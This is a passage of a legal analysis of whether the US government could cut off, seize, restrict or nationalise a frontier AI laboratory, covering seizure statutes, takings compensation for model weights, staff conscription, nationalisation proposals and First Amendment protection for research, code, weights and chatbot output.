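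But the government might not need to win that argument. Telephone and internet networks are much closer to what Congress had in mind, and in 2010 supporters of a Senate cybersecurity bill said that section 706 already let the President shut such networks down in wartime. He could order a network company to close the lines that serve a particular data centre. The developer could then no longer reach its customers, American or foreign, though it would keep its weights and could continue training on data it already had on site.

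## Could the government seize an AI laboratory?

The emergency powers in IEEPA don't cover an American company's own property, and even the wartime confiscation clause covers only hostile foreigners. A President would need other authority to take over an American AI laboratory. He probably couldn't rely on the Constitution alone, because the Supreme Court rejected that argument after President Truman seized the steel industry in 1952. Two surviving statutes let the government take over a plant whose owner won't fill military orders. They fit a data centre better than a file of model weights, and neither lets officials force the staff to work.

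### The steel seizure of 1952

The dispute behind the Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) began in late 1951, during the Korean War, when the steel companies and their workers couldn't agree on a new contract. President Truman referred the matter to a federal wage board, which proposed terms in March 1952. The union accepted them, the companies refused, and the union called a national strike for 12:01 a.m. on April 9. A few hours before the deadline, Truman ordered the Commerce Secretary to take possession of most of the country's steel mills.

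Little changed at the mills. The companies' presidents kept running them, now as managers for the United States, and the companies could still pay dividends. Truman reported to Congress twice in the next two weeks, but Congress took no action. The companies obeyed under protest and sued.

Fifty-five days after Truman's order, on June 2, the Court ruled against him by six votes to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the President's power had to come from a statute or from the Constitution. The government admitted it hadn't met the conditions of the two statutes that allowed it to take property. It called the DPA's seizure procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis. Black also rejected the argument that Truman could seize mills as commander of the armed forces to keep them producing. Congress could authorise such a seizure, but in 1947 it had rejected a general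 power to seize plants during strikes.

Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result but wrote separately. Courts often cite his opinion to decide whether a President has exceeded his authority, as Open Casebook's *Youngstown v. Sawyer* notes. He divided presidential action into three categories:

- The President's power is greatest when Congress has expressly or impliedly authorised the action.
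- If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the President acts in a "zone of twilight", where the answer may depend on the circumstances.
- The President's power is weakest when he acts against the express or implied will of Congress. He then has to rely on constitutional powers that Congress can't override.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the weakest category.

### A laboratory seized without a statute

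Suppose a laboratory refuses to sell its newest model to the Pentagon, and the President then sends officials to occupy the laboratory's offices and copy the model's weights, citing only his duty to defend the country.

The government would argue that this falls in the zone of twilight, because the 1947 vote was about strikes and Congress has never voted on whether a President may seize an AI company. The developer would reply that Congress has legislated on seizure many times and has always attached conditions. Justice Felix Frankfurter counted at least 16 such laws between 1916 and 1952. For example, *Executive Order 9473* (Roosevelt, 1944), issued under one wartime power, directed the War Department to take over nickel plants around Huntington, West Virginia, but required it to leave within sixty days of restoring their output. A President who ignores the conditions in today's seizure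 statutes arguably acts against the will of Congress.

The developer's argument seems stronger, at least when the dispute is about price or contract terms. Jackson specifically rejected the idea that the military needs no legal authority to seize people or property it considers essential.

The government would have a stronger case for seizure in a sudden emergency. Justice Harold Burton left open what a President could do about an imminent invasion or attack, and Justice Tom Clark thought the President had extensive power in a grave emergency if Congress had not set a procedure for dealing with it. Counting the three dissenters, five justices had not ruled out seizure in a real catastrophe. If foreign spies were copying a dangerous model and its owner refused to disconnect the servers, officials would have a decent argument for cutting the power for a day, but a much weaker one for running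 the company for six months.

Frankfurter also left open whether the president could order a short seizure that would end automatically unless Congress approved it. That question could matter more for AI than it did for steel, because officials could copy the weights on the first day and keep the copy after returning the building. A court could order them to delete it, but the laboratory would struggle to verify that they had. To prevent the copying, the laboratory would need a judge to act before it finished. In the steel case, a district judge took 22 days to issue an injunction, and an appeals court suspended it the same day.

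### Statutes that allow the government to take possession

The most obvious authority for seizing a laboratory was Title II of the original DPA, which let the President requisition equipment, supplies, materials and facilities for national defense. Congress let it expire in 1953, and the surviving titles don't replace it.

The broadest remaining power is section 18 of the Military Selective Service Act, "Utilization of industry" (50 U.S.C. 3816), part of the 1948 draft law. It lets the President order "articles or materials" from anyone who operates a "plant, mine, or other facility" capable of producing them. Congress must have authorised the government to buy them exclusively for the armed forces or for the former Atomic Energy Commission's work. If the owner refuses or fails to fill the order, the President may immediately seize and operate the plant. The section doesn't require a war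 or a declared emergency.

Section 18 would be slow to use against a large AI company. For an order worth more than $25 million, the President must notify the armed services committees and wait for 60 days of congressional session, during which either chamber can vote to block the order. An order for the complete weights of a leading model would almost certainly exceed $25 million. The Supreme Court held in 1983 that one chamber can't veto executive action by itself, so the veto is probably invalid, but the waiting period might still apply.

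Section 18 is stronger than the DPA in one respect, because it expressly covers plants that the President thinks an owner could readily convert to make the ordered product. This would help the government demand a retrained model. The section also applies when an owner fails to fill an order, not only when the owner refuses. A laboratory that honestly tried to remove a model's refusals but delivered a worse model could therefore lose possession of its plant.

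But section 18, unlike the DPA, doesn't mention services. A laboratory that only sells answers generated on its own servers could argue that it produces no articles, citing *ClearCorrect* (2015), in which an appeals court held that "articles" in a tariff statute meant material things, not digital files. The government could answer that it was ordering hard drives with the weights on them.

Section 18 also lets the government take possession only of a facility "of such person", meaning the company that received the order. Many AI developers rent computing power from cloud companies, so officials who seized a developer's own premises might get little more than offices and laptops. They could send an order to the cloud company instead, but that company might not be able to produce the model.

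The wartime alternative is 10 U.S.C. 4882, *Industrial mobilization* (numbered 2538 until January 2022). It allows the President to order products and materials "in time of war or when war is imminent". If the owner refuses, the President may seize any plant that can make arms, ammunition or necessary supplies for the armed forces, or that could readily be adapted to make them. There is no $25 million limit or waiting period. The section doesn't define "imminent", and a judge would probably be reluctant to contradict the President during a military crisis. A laboratory could still argue that training a model isn't manufacturing and that a data centre isn't a plant. An older provision, 50 U.S.C. 82 (*Procurement of ships and material during war*), is even more industrial in its wording, since it covers factories equipped to produce ships or war material for the Navy.

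General condemnation law (40 U.S.C. 3113 and 3114) covers real estate. Officials who already have authority to acquire real estate can take it through a court, and can get title quickly by depositing the estimated price. This would cover a data centre's site, building and probably its built-in cooling equipment. Chips in removable racks look more like movable property, and a weights file isn't real estate.

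The government also has a standing power to use patented inventions without permission. Under 28 U.S.C. 1498, the owner can sue for "reasonable and entire compensation" but can't get an order to stop the use. The same section lets the government, or a contractor acting with its consent, use copyrighted works on similar terms. The Pentagon could therefore have a rival laboratory use a patented training method. Section 1498 doesn't require the patent owner to hand over its weights or explain anything left out of the patent.

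| Authority | Main condition | Weights | Data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPA, Title II | Expired in 1953 | No current power | No current power |
| 50 U.S.C. 3816 | Owner refuses or fails to fill an order for the armed forces | Doubtful, unless a file counts as an "article" | Probably, if the developer owns it |
| 10 U.S.C. 4882 | War or imminent war, and the owner refuses an order | Doubtful | Possibly, if it counts as a plant |
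| General condemnation | Existing authority and money to acquire the land | No | Land, building and fixtures |
| 28 U.S.C. 1498 | Government use of a patented or copyrighted work | Not as trade secrets | No |

The government would argue that possession of a plant under section 18 or section 4882 extends to whatever it needs to run the plant, including files on the servers. But Truman's 1952 order covered "plants, facilities, and other property", and neither statute uses language that broad. Even if officials could use the weights inside a seized data centre, the statutes treat possession as a rental and don't clearly allow the government to keep a copy when it leaves.

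### Are model weights property?

AI companies rely mainly on trade-secret law to protect their model weights. Musser (2026) explains in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* that weights come from a mathematical process, so they lack the human authorship that copyright requires, and that patents cover only some AI inventions.

The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984) that trade secrets are property under the Fifth Amendment. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million producing safety data on its pesticides and had given it to the Environmental Protection Agency. Congress later let the agency use one company's data to assess a competitor's product. The Court held that this could be a taking for data submitted between 1972 and 1978, when the law guaranteed confidentiality, but not for data submitted after the rules changed, because Monsanto knew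 the new terms when it applied.

A laboratory that has kept its weights on its own servers would be in a good position under this ruling, but one that gave them to a government testing centre would have to check what the agreement allowed. The Court also found it irrelevant that Monsanto could still use its own data, because the value of a secret lies in keeping others out. The government therefore couldn't justify copying the weights just because the laboratory still had them. But if the government kept its copy secret and used it only for its own work, the laboratory would still have its advantage over competitors, and a court might then award something like a licence fee. No court has decided how these principles apply to weights.

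The available remedy depends on whether Congress authorised the taking. In *Monsanto*, the Court set aside an injunction because the company could sue for compensation. In the steel case, it allowed an injunction, partly because earlier rulings made it doubtful that owners could recover money for an unlawful seizure. A laboratory that wants to block a seizure should therefore argue that no statute authorises it, but one that mainly wants compensation may be better off conceding that authority.

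### When the government has to pay

In 1943, the government took over coal mines for about five months to avert a strike. It flew the flag and posted signs declaring the mines government property, but the company's officials kept managing them. In *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951), the Supreme Court treated this as a real taking and made the government pay for operating losses caused by a wage increase it had required. Leaving a laboratory's executives in charge therefore wouldn't exempt the government from paying. Four justices thought the government should bear the losses of any business it takes over, which could be expensive with an unprofitable AI company.

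Temporary possession can also drive customers away permanently. During the Second World War, the Army took over a commercial laundry in Omaha for several years. In *Kimball Laundry* (1949), the Supreme Court held that the owner could claim compensation for the lost value of its customer routes as well as rent for the building. An AI developer whose customers had moved to a competitor would rely on this case.

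Owners have a harder time getting compensation for a restriction that leaves them in possession of their property. According to Musser, courts first ask whether the rule eliminates all economically beneficial use of the property. If it doesn't, they consider the economic loss, the owner's reasonable investment-backed expectations and the character of the government's action. Whether the first test applies to trade secrets is unsettled. When an appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law on disclosing tobacco ingredients, the two judges in the majority disagreed about whether it did.

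The closest wartime precedent favours the government. In 1942, officials ordered gold mines to close to free miners and equipment for more useful work. The Supreme Court held in *Central Eureka Mining* (1958) that this wasn't a taking, partly because the government had not occupied or used the mines. A ban on releasing a dangerous AI model could be similar. The developer's claim would be much stronger if the Pentagon used the model itself after banning everyone else from using it, because this would look more like appropriation than regulation. Musser adds that courts sometimes excuse the government from paying when it takes property in an emergency.

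### What three kinds of control might cost

A hypothetical new model would earn $6 billion after running costs before better models replace it. It would earn $3 billion in the first six months, $2 billion in the next six and $1 billion in the last six. Government customers would provide $300 million of the total.

If the government copies the weights for its own use, the laboratory loses the $300 million. A willing seller would also charge for the risk that the government's copy might leak. With a 10 percent chance of a leak that destroys half of the remaining $5.7 billion, that risk is worth:

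0.10 × 0.50 × $5.7 billion = $285 million

The total is about $585 million.

If the government takes exclusive possession of the model for the first six months, the laboratory loses $3 billion in earnings. The model, by then older, could earn another $3 billion after it is returned. If a fifth of the expected customers have left for good, the laboratory loses another $600 million.

In a final hypothetical case, the government bans commercial release but lets the laboratory use the model for research and sell it to federal agencies. The laboratory loses $5.7 billion.

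| Government action | Laboratory's loss | Plausible award |
|---|---|---|
| Secret copy for government use | $585 million | A licence fee of about this amount |
| Exclusive possession for six months | $3.6 billion | $3 billion in rent, and perhaps $600 million for lost customers |
| Ban on commercial release | $5.7 billion | Possibly nothing |

The ban causes the largest loss but gives the laboratory the weakest claim to compensation, because the laboratory keeps the weights and can still use them in some ways. An administration worried about cost would therefore have a reason to restrict a model instead of seizing it.

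Compensation would be harder to calculate in a real case, because there are few comparable sales and revenue forecasts for AI companies are very uncertain. The model's value to the military also wouldn't entitle the laboratory to more, since courts generally measure what the owner lost rather than what the government gained.

### Can the government make the staff work?

Neither section 18 nor section 4882 requires employees to stay after the government takes over. Section 18 preserves state and federal employment laws at a seized plant. Its criminal penalties, up to three years in prison, apply to companies and officers who willfully disobey an order, so an engineer doesn't commit that offence by resigning.

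The Thirteenth Amendment forbids involuntary servitude, except as punishment for a crime. Congress might still try to draft engineers into the military, since the Supreme Court has upheld conscription, but it would have to restore the general power to draft people, which expired in 1973. In 1946, President Truman asked Congress for power to draft striking railway workers. The House agreed, but the Senate refused.

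In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a former technical employee of a leading laboratory, argues that staff matter more in AI than they did in steel. He says that there is no written recipe for a leading model, and that a few researchers can determine whether a laboratory stays ahead. Many are already rich, and California doesn't enforce agreements that would stop them from joining a competitor. In his scenario, government pressure makes people work less hard, important researchers leave, and officials end up controlling a company that has fallen behind.

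That outcome is plausible but not inevitable. The steel executives kept working under protest, and some researchers might stay out of patriotism or to keep the model safe. The government would also need far fewer people if it seized a model only to use its current hacking abilities, or to stop anyone else from using them, and didn't try to build a successor. For a long research programme, though, it would probably have to persuade the staff to stay and pay them well.

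### Is nationalisation legally feasible?

Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, considers outright seizure unlikely in most democracies. He expects governments to gain control through equity stakes, purchasing, export controls and security vetoes, which he considers a form of nationalisation that has already begun. jhallard, who says he isn't offering legal analysis, assumes that a determined government can rewrite the law or use eminent domain. That is reasonable if Congress acts, but much less so for a President acting alone, who would face the same objection as Truman.

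Other writers argue mainly about whether nationalisation is desirable. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) supports nationalisation only if the companies lose investors' support. Losing that support would also make nationalisation legally easier, since a company short of money might sell willingly and at a lower price. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) argues that oligarchs should not control a technology it compares to a weapon of mass destruction. Adam Thierer opposes government control in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). David Sacks has also warned against nationalisation, according to *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (Ma, 2026).

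Some of the companies have been open to partial public ownership. Fortune (2026) cites reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, privately suggested a government stake to administration officials. Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* contrasts Truman's seizure with the stakes the Trump administration took in other companies with their consent. If the owners freely agree, the President doesn't need the power to seize a company, but he still needs legal authority to spend the money and hold the shares.

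Senator Bernie Sanders proposed something closer to nationalisation in June 2026. PYMNTS's *Bernie Sanders Prepping Bill To Give the Public 50% Stakes* describes a planned bill that would transfer half the stock of the largest AI companies to the government, with voting rights and equal representation on their boards. An act of Congress would put the President in Jackson's strongest category, but it wouldn't remove the Fifth Amendment problem, because shares are property. Supporters could defend a transfer without compensation as a tax collected in stock, since courts rarely treat taxes as takings. If that argument failed, the government would owe about $500 billion for half of a company worth $1 trillion.

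## Does the First Amendment protect AI research, code and weights?

A First Amendment claim can block a government order, while the Fifth Amendment usually provides compensation after the government has acted. A developer that wants to keep publishing, or keep its model online, would therefore probably bring the First Amendment claim first. That claim would be strong for a research paper, fairly strong for training code the developer wants to publish, and much weaker for a weights file. Judges have only begun to consider whether a model's answers are anyone's speech.

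### How courts test a restriction on speech

A judge first has to decide whether the First Amendment covers the restricted activity. If it doesn't, the government needs little more than a rational reason for the restriction. If it does, the test depends on the kind of restriction.

Prior restraints face the hardest test, which goes back to *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). A Minnesota law let judges shut down "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspapers as public nuisances, and a judge used it against a Minneapolis weekly that had accused officials of protecting gangsters. The Supreme Court struck down the law 5–4. The majority thought a publisher should normally face any penalty after publication, not a ban beforehand. Chief Justice Charles Hughes allowed a few exceptions, such as wartime bans on publishing the sailing dates of troopships or the number and location of troops.

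The Court applied this rule to national security in the Pentagon Papers case, *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971). It held by six votes to three that the government had not met its "heavy burden", but all nine justices wrote separate opinions. Justice Potter Stewart, joined by Justice Byron White, wasn't convinced that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. Lawyers usually quote those words as the test, although only two justices endorsed them. Justice William Brennan wanted proof that publication would inevitably cause something comparable to endangering a ship already at sea. White added that the newspapers might face criminal charges after publication.

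For most other restrictions, courts use either strict or intermediate scrutiny:

- Strict scrutiny applies when the government restricts speech because of its content. The court asks whether the restriction serves a compelling interest and whether a less restrictive measure would do the job. The government usually loses.
- Intermediate scrutiny applies when the restriction has some other aim and affects speech as a side effect. The court asks whether it furthers an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. The government often wins.

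Licensing schemes also have to meet procedural requirements. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a censor who wants to stop a film must decide quickly, go to court promptly and carry the burden of proof. Export licensing for software may have to meet similar requirements if the First Amendment covers the software.

### The encryption cases

In the 1990s, the government controlled exports of encryption software much as it controlled weapons. The State Department ran the controls until 1996, when the President moved most of them to the Commerce Department. Under the Commerce rules, posting encryption code on an ordinary website counted as exporting it. Three people sued because they wanted to share such code.

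Philip Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department about exporting a book on cryptography and a disk containing source code printed in the book. The department let him export the book but not the disk. In *Karn v. Department of State* (1996), a trial judge in Washington assumed, without deciding, that the code was speech, but ruled for the government because he thought officials had restricted the disk for what a computer could do with it, not for any idea it contained. According to a Belfer Center discussion of the three lawsuits, an appeals court later sent the case back. Karn never got a final ruling on whether code is speech.

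Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, had more success at first. A trial judge agreed that Snuffle's source code was speech, and on May 6, 1999, a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, upheld his victory two to one. The majority found that cryptographers used source code to express ideas precisely and check each other's work. It treated the licence requirement as a prior restraint without adequate safeguards, because officials had too much discretion and applicants had no real chance of court review.

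The decision stood for less than five months. The government asked for a rehearing in June, according to the Department of Justice's *United States Seeks Rehearing of Encryption Decision* (1999). On September 30, Chief Judge Hug withdrew the opinion and ordered a larger panel to rehear the case (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, 1999). The government then loosened its rules, and the appeals court sent the case back in April 2000 without rehearing it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. The best-known "code is speech" opinion is therefore not binding precedent, even in California.

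Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online for his course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department told him that he could export a printed textbook chapter containing such code but might need a licence for the electronic version. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), Chief Judge Martin wrote for the Sixth Circuit that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. He compared it to a musical score, which musicians can read but most people can't. In his view, a court should consider what the code does at the next stage, when it weighs the government's reasons under intermediate scrutiny. Martin accepted that national security could outweigh free speech. The decision therefore established that source code is protected in the Sixth Circuit, but the court sent the case back without deciding whether the export controls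 were constitutional.

The government's side gained more from *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), which did not involve exports. Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, posted a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. Film studios sued him under a copyright law that forbids distributing such tools. The Second Circuit, based in New York, accepted that programmers communicate through code, even when it is machine-readable. But it upheld an order that stopped Corley from posting the program or knowingly linking to it. The judges compared the program to a skeleton key. They thought Congress had restricted it because it unlocked DVDs, regardless of what it might also teach a reader, so they applied intermediate scrutiny. They also stressed that anyone could run the program with one click and send it around the world.

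### A narrower rule in 2026

On February 12, 2026, the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, held that the First Amendment can cover code but does not cover purely functional code that nobody uses, or intends to use, to express anything (*Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Krause 2026). Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files that let people make plastic guns on 3D printers. New Jersey had made it a crime to give such files to residents who weren't licensed gun manufacturers.

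She rejected Junger's comparison with music because a musical score has no purely functional use, whereas code can make a machine do something without communicating an idea to anyone. She also warned that a blanket rule protecting code would cover viruses and ransomware. Being able to teach somebody something isn't enough to earn protection, since robbing a bank would also teach an observer how to rob one.

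Krause told courts to look at:

- the technical form of the code;
- how people use it;
- who is communicating with whom, or with what;
- the purposes for which the code operates;
- what the code communicates, if anything.

Defense Distributed lost because its complaint didn't supply these facts. The complaint listed file types and asserted that they had scientific and political value, and the company declined the trial court's invitation to add detail. So the Third Circuit never decided whether gun files are speech. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) even described the ruling as improving technology companies' chances, because the court agreed that some code qualifies as speech.

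Defense Distributed (2026) has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers communicative code "without more", arguing that the Third Circuit has created a split with other appeals courts. New Jersey filed its opposition on November 25, 2026, and as of early December the justices had not decided whether to take the case (Supreme Court docket, *Defense Distributed v. Davenport*, 2026). A ruling could matter far more to AI developers than to gun makers.

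### A research paper

Suppose officials order the privately funded laboratory in the earlier example not to publish a paper on its training method, which makes models much better at finding software flaws. A technical paper is clearly speech and the order is clearly a prior restraint, so the government would have to show that publication would cause something close to direct, immediate and irreparable damage.

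The government would have difficulty justifying an order that blocked publication of most AI research. Before a paper on training models to find software flaws could hurt anyone, another group would have to understand the method, find enough chips, spend weeks or months training a model, and use it in an attack. Meanwhile, software companies could use the same method to find and repair flaws in their own products. Officials might be right that publication is dangerous on balance, but *Near* and the Pentagon Papers case require a much closer connection between publication and harm.

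The government would have a better argument if the paper included a working attack on the software that runs power stations. A criminal could use the attack within hours, and a court could limit an order against publication to the few weeks engineers needed to fix the flaw. The trial judge in the *Progressive* case blocked an article on much weaker evidence of immediate harm, although that article concerned hydrogen bombs and a statute authorized injunctions.

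A technical paper from a company seems likely to get as much protection as one from a university, though Mark and Scher think company research might get less. Courts give less protection to commercial speech, but that category mainly covers advertising and other proposals to do business, not everything a company's employees write.

Researchers can give up much of this protection by contract. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), a former CIA officer had published a book without the agency review he had promised to seek. The Supreme Court made him hand over his profits even though the government didn't claim that the book contained classified information. An AI engineer who signs a similar agreement to work on a Pentagon project would have little hope of relying on the First Amendment after publishing without review.

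### Training code

Training code is usually source code in languages such as Python, which engineers read and discuss. Mark and Scher are right that the First Amendment probably protects it when it accompanies a paper, since other researchers can read it to learn exactly what the paper's authors did. In the Sixth Circuit, *Junger* would support protection even for code that a developer posted without a paper.

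The same code might get no protection in another setting. If a company copies its training program to a data centre in Singapore to run it there, it isn't using the code to explain anything to anyone. Under Krause's test, the government could argue that this is a functional use. A licence requirement for the Singapore transfer would therefore be easier to defend than one for posting the code on a public website.

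If officials restricted a public posting, the level of scrutiny would depend heavily on their reason. They could say they were concerned only with what a computer does when it runs the code, the argument that succeeded in *Corley*. But a foreign laboratory with good engineers might instead read the code, learn the method and write a better version. If the government's real aim is to prevent that, it is restricting the code because of the ideas it conveys, and the developer would have a good argument for strict scrutiny.

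A researcher who needed a licence to publish code could also revive the *Bernstein* panel's procedural objection that officials had broad discretion and courts had too little control over it. The researcher could cite ECRA's exemption from the usual law on judicial review. The *Bernstein* opinion has no force as precedent, but another judge could find its reasoning persuasive. The EAR's exclusion for published material usually prevents this conflict. The Harvard Law Review essay on the June order describes that exclusion as a way of writing First Amendment values into the regulations.

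### A weights file

Advocates of open models make two rather different arguments that weights are speech.

One argument for protecting weights is that they express their makers' choices. A developer selects the training data, decides what counts as a good answer, and rewards the model for giving such answers. Anthropic, for example, has published a long document on the values it wants Claude to have. A developer could compare its model to an edited anthology, whose editor makes expressive choices even if other people wrote all the text.

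The other argument is that researchers communicate by sharing weights. Someone who studies how a model stores facts needs the file, and sharing it may be the only precise way to show a colleague the evidence. A comment by the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla, quoted in Lawfare, relied on the source-code cases to warn that courts might find that export controls on publishing weights "unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue". EFF, a digital-rights group that challenged the encryption controls in the 1990s, argues more broadly that freedom of expression requires public access to tools such as language models.

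Mark and Scher answer that nobody discusses a model's billions or trillions of parameters one by one, as cryptographers could discuss Snuffle. They consider weights more like object code than source code because the numbers determine how a machine responds to inputs. But they overstate *Bernstein*, because, as Krause points out, the panel expressed no opinion on object code. *Corley* treated object code as potentially protected when one programmer communicates with another, so weights could be protected even if they resemble object code.

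The anthology argument still has a serious weakness. Unlike an anthology, a weights file doesn't let a reader see what its maker chose, because it shows only numbers. Much of a model's behaviour also comes from patterns in the data that nobody selected or even noticed. A government lawyer would add that weights seem to lack the human authorship that copyright requires. Copyright and free speech have different tests, but a developer would find it awkward to claim the weights as its own expression in one court and call them a product of mathematical optimisation in another.

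The research argument is better because it depends on how people use the file. Krause's test could easily cover a university group that posts weights so others can check its findings, but not a company that sends the same weights to a customer's servers. Her comparison of code with aeronautical charts supports this distinction, though it would be strange to protect a file in one transfer and not in another. Another court had treated such charts more like a compass than a book, even though they convey information.

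Even if weights are speech, a court would probably apply intermediate scrutiny to a general control such as the January 2025 rule, whose threshold depended on the amount of computation and not on any message. The government would have an important interest in keeping hacking tools from foreign militaries, but it would still need evidence. Martin, quoting the Supreme Court, wrote that the harms must be "real, not merely conjectural" and that the rule must actually reduce them. If a comparable Chinese model were already free to download, a developer could argue that restricting its own release would do little to reduce the danger.

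During the June dispute, some people claimed that AI models are speech. *The Once and Future Fable 5*, a commentary on the dispute, accepts that code is technically speech but replies that the government already regulates a lot of speech. That reply is mostly right. A developer who persuaded a judge that the First Amendment covers weights would get a useful hearing on the government's evidence, but could still lose.

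### What a model writes

A model's answers look much more like ordinary speech than its weights do, since people read them. The difficulty is identifying the speaker.

The user has the easiest claim to protection. If a novelist or campaigner publishes a text drafted with a chatbot, the text is the user's speech. Mark and Scher compare this to spending money on political advertisements, which the Supreme Court protects because it amplifies human speech. They think it matters little that the tool sometimes produces something the user didn't expect. Courts have already protected such users. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, the maker of an AI parody of a campaign advertisement challenged a California law on deceptive election content. A federal judge blocked most of the law in October 2024 and struck it down in 2025.

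The developer could also claim to be the speaker, relying on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Florida and Texas had restricted how large social media platforms remove, rank and label posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts hadn't considered the full range of the laws' applications. But Justice Elena Kagan, writing for a majority, explained that a platform engages in expression when it applies its own standards to decide which posts appear in a feed. She added that a state may not interfere merely because it wants a better balance of views.

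A developer that trains its model to refuse racist jokes or to present both sides of an election is also applying standards. The comparison is imperfect because a platform selects posts people have written, whereas a model generates new text that no person has seen. Several justices noticed the problem. Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a human makes an expressive choice if a platform tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and lets the tool decide what that means. Justice Samuel Alito pointed out that even the people who create AI systems may not understand why the systems make particular decisions.

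A trial judge in Florida faced the question more directly in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the maker of a chatbot after her 14-year-old son, who had used it heavily, killed himself. The company argued that the First Amendment barred her claims. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of them to continue and said she wasn't prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, but she let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her decision.

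Listeners' rights may be the best basis for protecting a chatbot's answers, because courts wouldn't have to decide whether a machine can speak. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court protected Americans who wanted to receive communist propaganda from abroad, regardless of whether its foreign authors had rights. Someone who asks a chatbot about tax policy has a similar interest in getting the answer. Mark and Scher object that having a listener doesn't make a sound speech, because someone must also intend to communicate. But if a court fully accepted that argument, the government could order a chatbot never to criticise the President, which judges seem very unlikely to permit.

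TechFreedom's *AI Outputs Are Protected by the First Amendment* goes further, arguing that most current proposals to regulate models' answers restrict content and would fail strict scrutiny. Some would probably survive. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court applied a demanding test and still upheld a ban on giving foreign terrorist groups expert advice, even on peaceful activities. A law against letting a model teach those groups how to break into computers would also have a good chance of being upheld.

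The protection is also weaker when nobody considers a program's output before it is acted on. In *Vartuli* (2000), the Second Circuit held that software signals telling customers when to buy and sell currency futures weren't protected speech as marketed, because the sellers had told customers to follow them mechanically. Many AI agents now write and carry out commands without waiting for a person. A rule on what such an agent may do to a computer network would look much more like a rule on machinery than one on books.

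### TikTok and national security

In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court considered a law Congress passed in April 2024 that forbade American companies to distribute or host TikTok unless ByteDance sold it. TikTok had about 170 million American users. The government gave much the same reasons as in 2020: China could obtain Americans' personal data and secretly manipulate what they saw.

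The Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law without dissent on January 17, 2025, two days before it was due to take effect. The Court assumed, without deciding, that the law burdened speech, and applied intermediate scrutiny because the government's concern about data collection had nothing to do with what anyone said on TikTok. The justices found the law suitably tailored, since TikTok could continue if ByteDance sold it, and they gave substantial weight to the government's judgment about China. They concluded Congress would have passed the law over data collection alone, so they didn't need to rely on the concern about manipulation.

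This helps the government in AI cases because it shows that a security measure can close a major channel of expression and still get only intermediate scrutiny. Officials defending an order like the one in June would say that they were controlling who could use a dangerous capability, regardless of what users wanted to write. They would add that foreigners outside the United States have no First Amendment rights of their own, as the Supreme Court held in a 2020 case about foreign aid groups.

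But the ruling depended on facts that Anthropic's situation lacked. The Court accepted different treatment for TikTok because a foreign adversary had power over its owner, and Anthropic is an American company. Congress also wrote the TikTok law after long consideration and allowed 270 days for a sale, while Anthropic had to comply the same evening in June. The Court called its ruling narrow, and a judge could reasonably refuse to extend it to an order that an official wrote for one domestic company.

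The reason for an AI order could also be harder to separate from content than in TikTok's case. TikTok's data collection was separate from showing videos, but if officials restrict a chatbot because it explains how to attack a network, the harm comes from what the chatbot tells the user. The developer could argue for strict scrutiny and propose less restrictive measures, such as a better filter or a limit on cybersecurity questions. Anthropic trained a new filter within three weeks of the June order, and a judge would want to know why the government couldn't have asked for that filter before also cutting off help with essays and spreadsheets. Another Lawfare article similarly advises lawmakers to identify precisely which part of an AI system they want to regulate, because the parts raise different free-speech problems.

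An agency that wants to restrict an AI model may also have to show the developer's lawyers at least some of its evidence. The government offered the Supreme Court classified evidence that TikTok's lawyers couldn't see. The Court didn't consider it, and Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote separately that he was pleased it hadn't.

### Would forced retraining compel speech?

The First Amendment also limits the government's power to make people express things they don't believe. In *West Virginia v. Barnette* (1943), the Supreme Court held that public schools couldn't force children to salute the flag. It has since held that a state couldn't make parade organisers include a group whose message they rejected (*Hurley*, 1995) or make a designer create wedding websites for same-sex couples against her beliefs (*303 Creative*, 2023).

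Suppose the Pentagon used the DPA to order Anthropic to train a version of Claude that helps with autonomous weapons. Anthropic would argue that Claude's refusals express a moral position, and that the order would make its engineers write examples and instructions that contradict that position. Apple made a similar argument in its dispute with the FBI over unlocking iPhones, but no court ruled on it.

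The government would rely on *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006). Several law schools didn't want military recruiters on campus because they objected to the military's policy on gay service members, and Congress passed a law that threatened their universities' federal funding if they kept the recruiters out. The Supreme Court upheld the law unanimously, reasoning that it regulated what the schools did, not what they said, and that nobody would mistake the recruiters' views for the schools' own. Similarly, an officer using a military version of Claude on a classified network would know that the Pentagon had ordered it that way, and the public would never see its answers.

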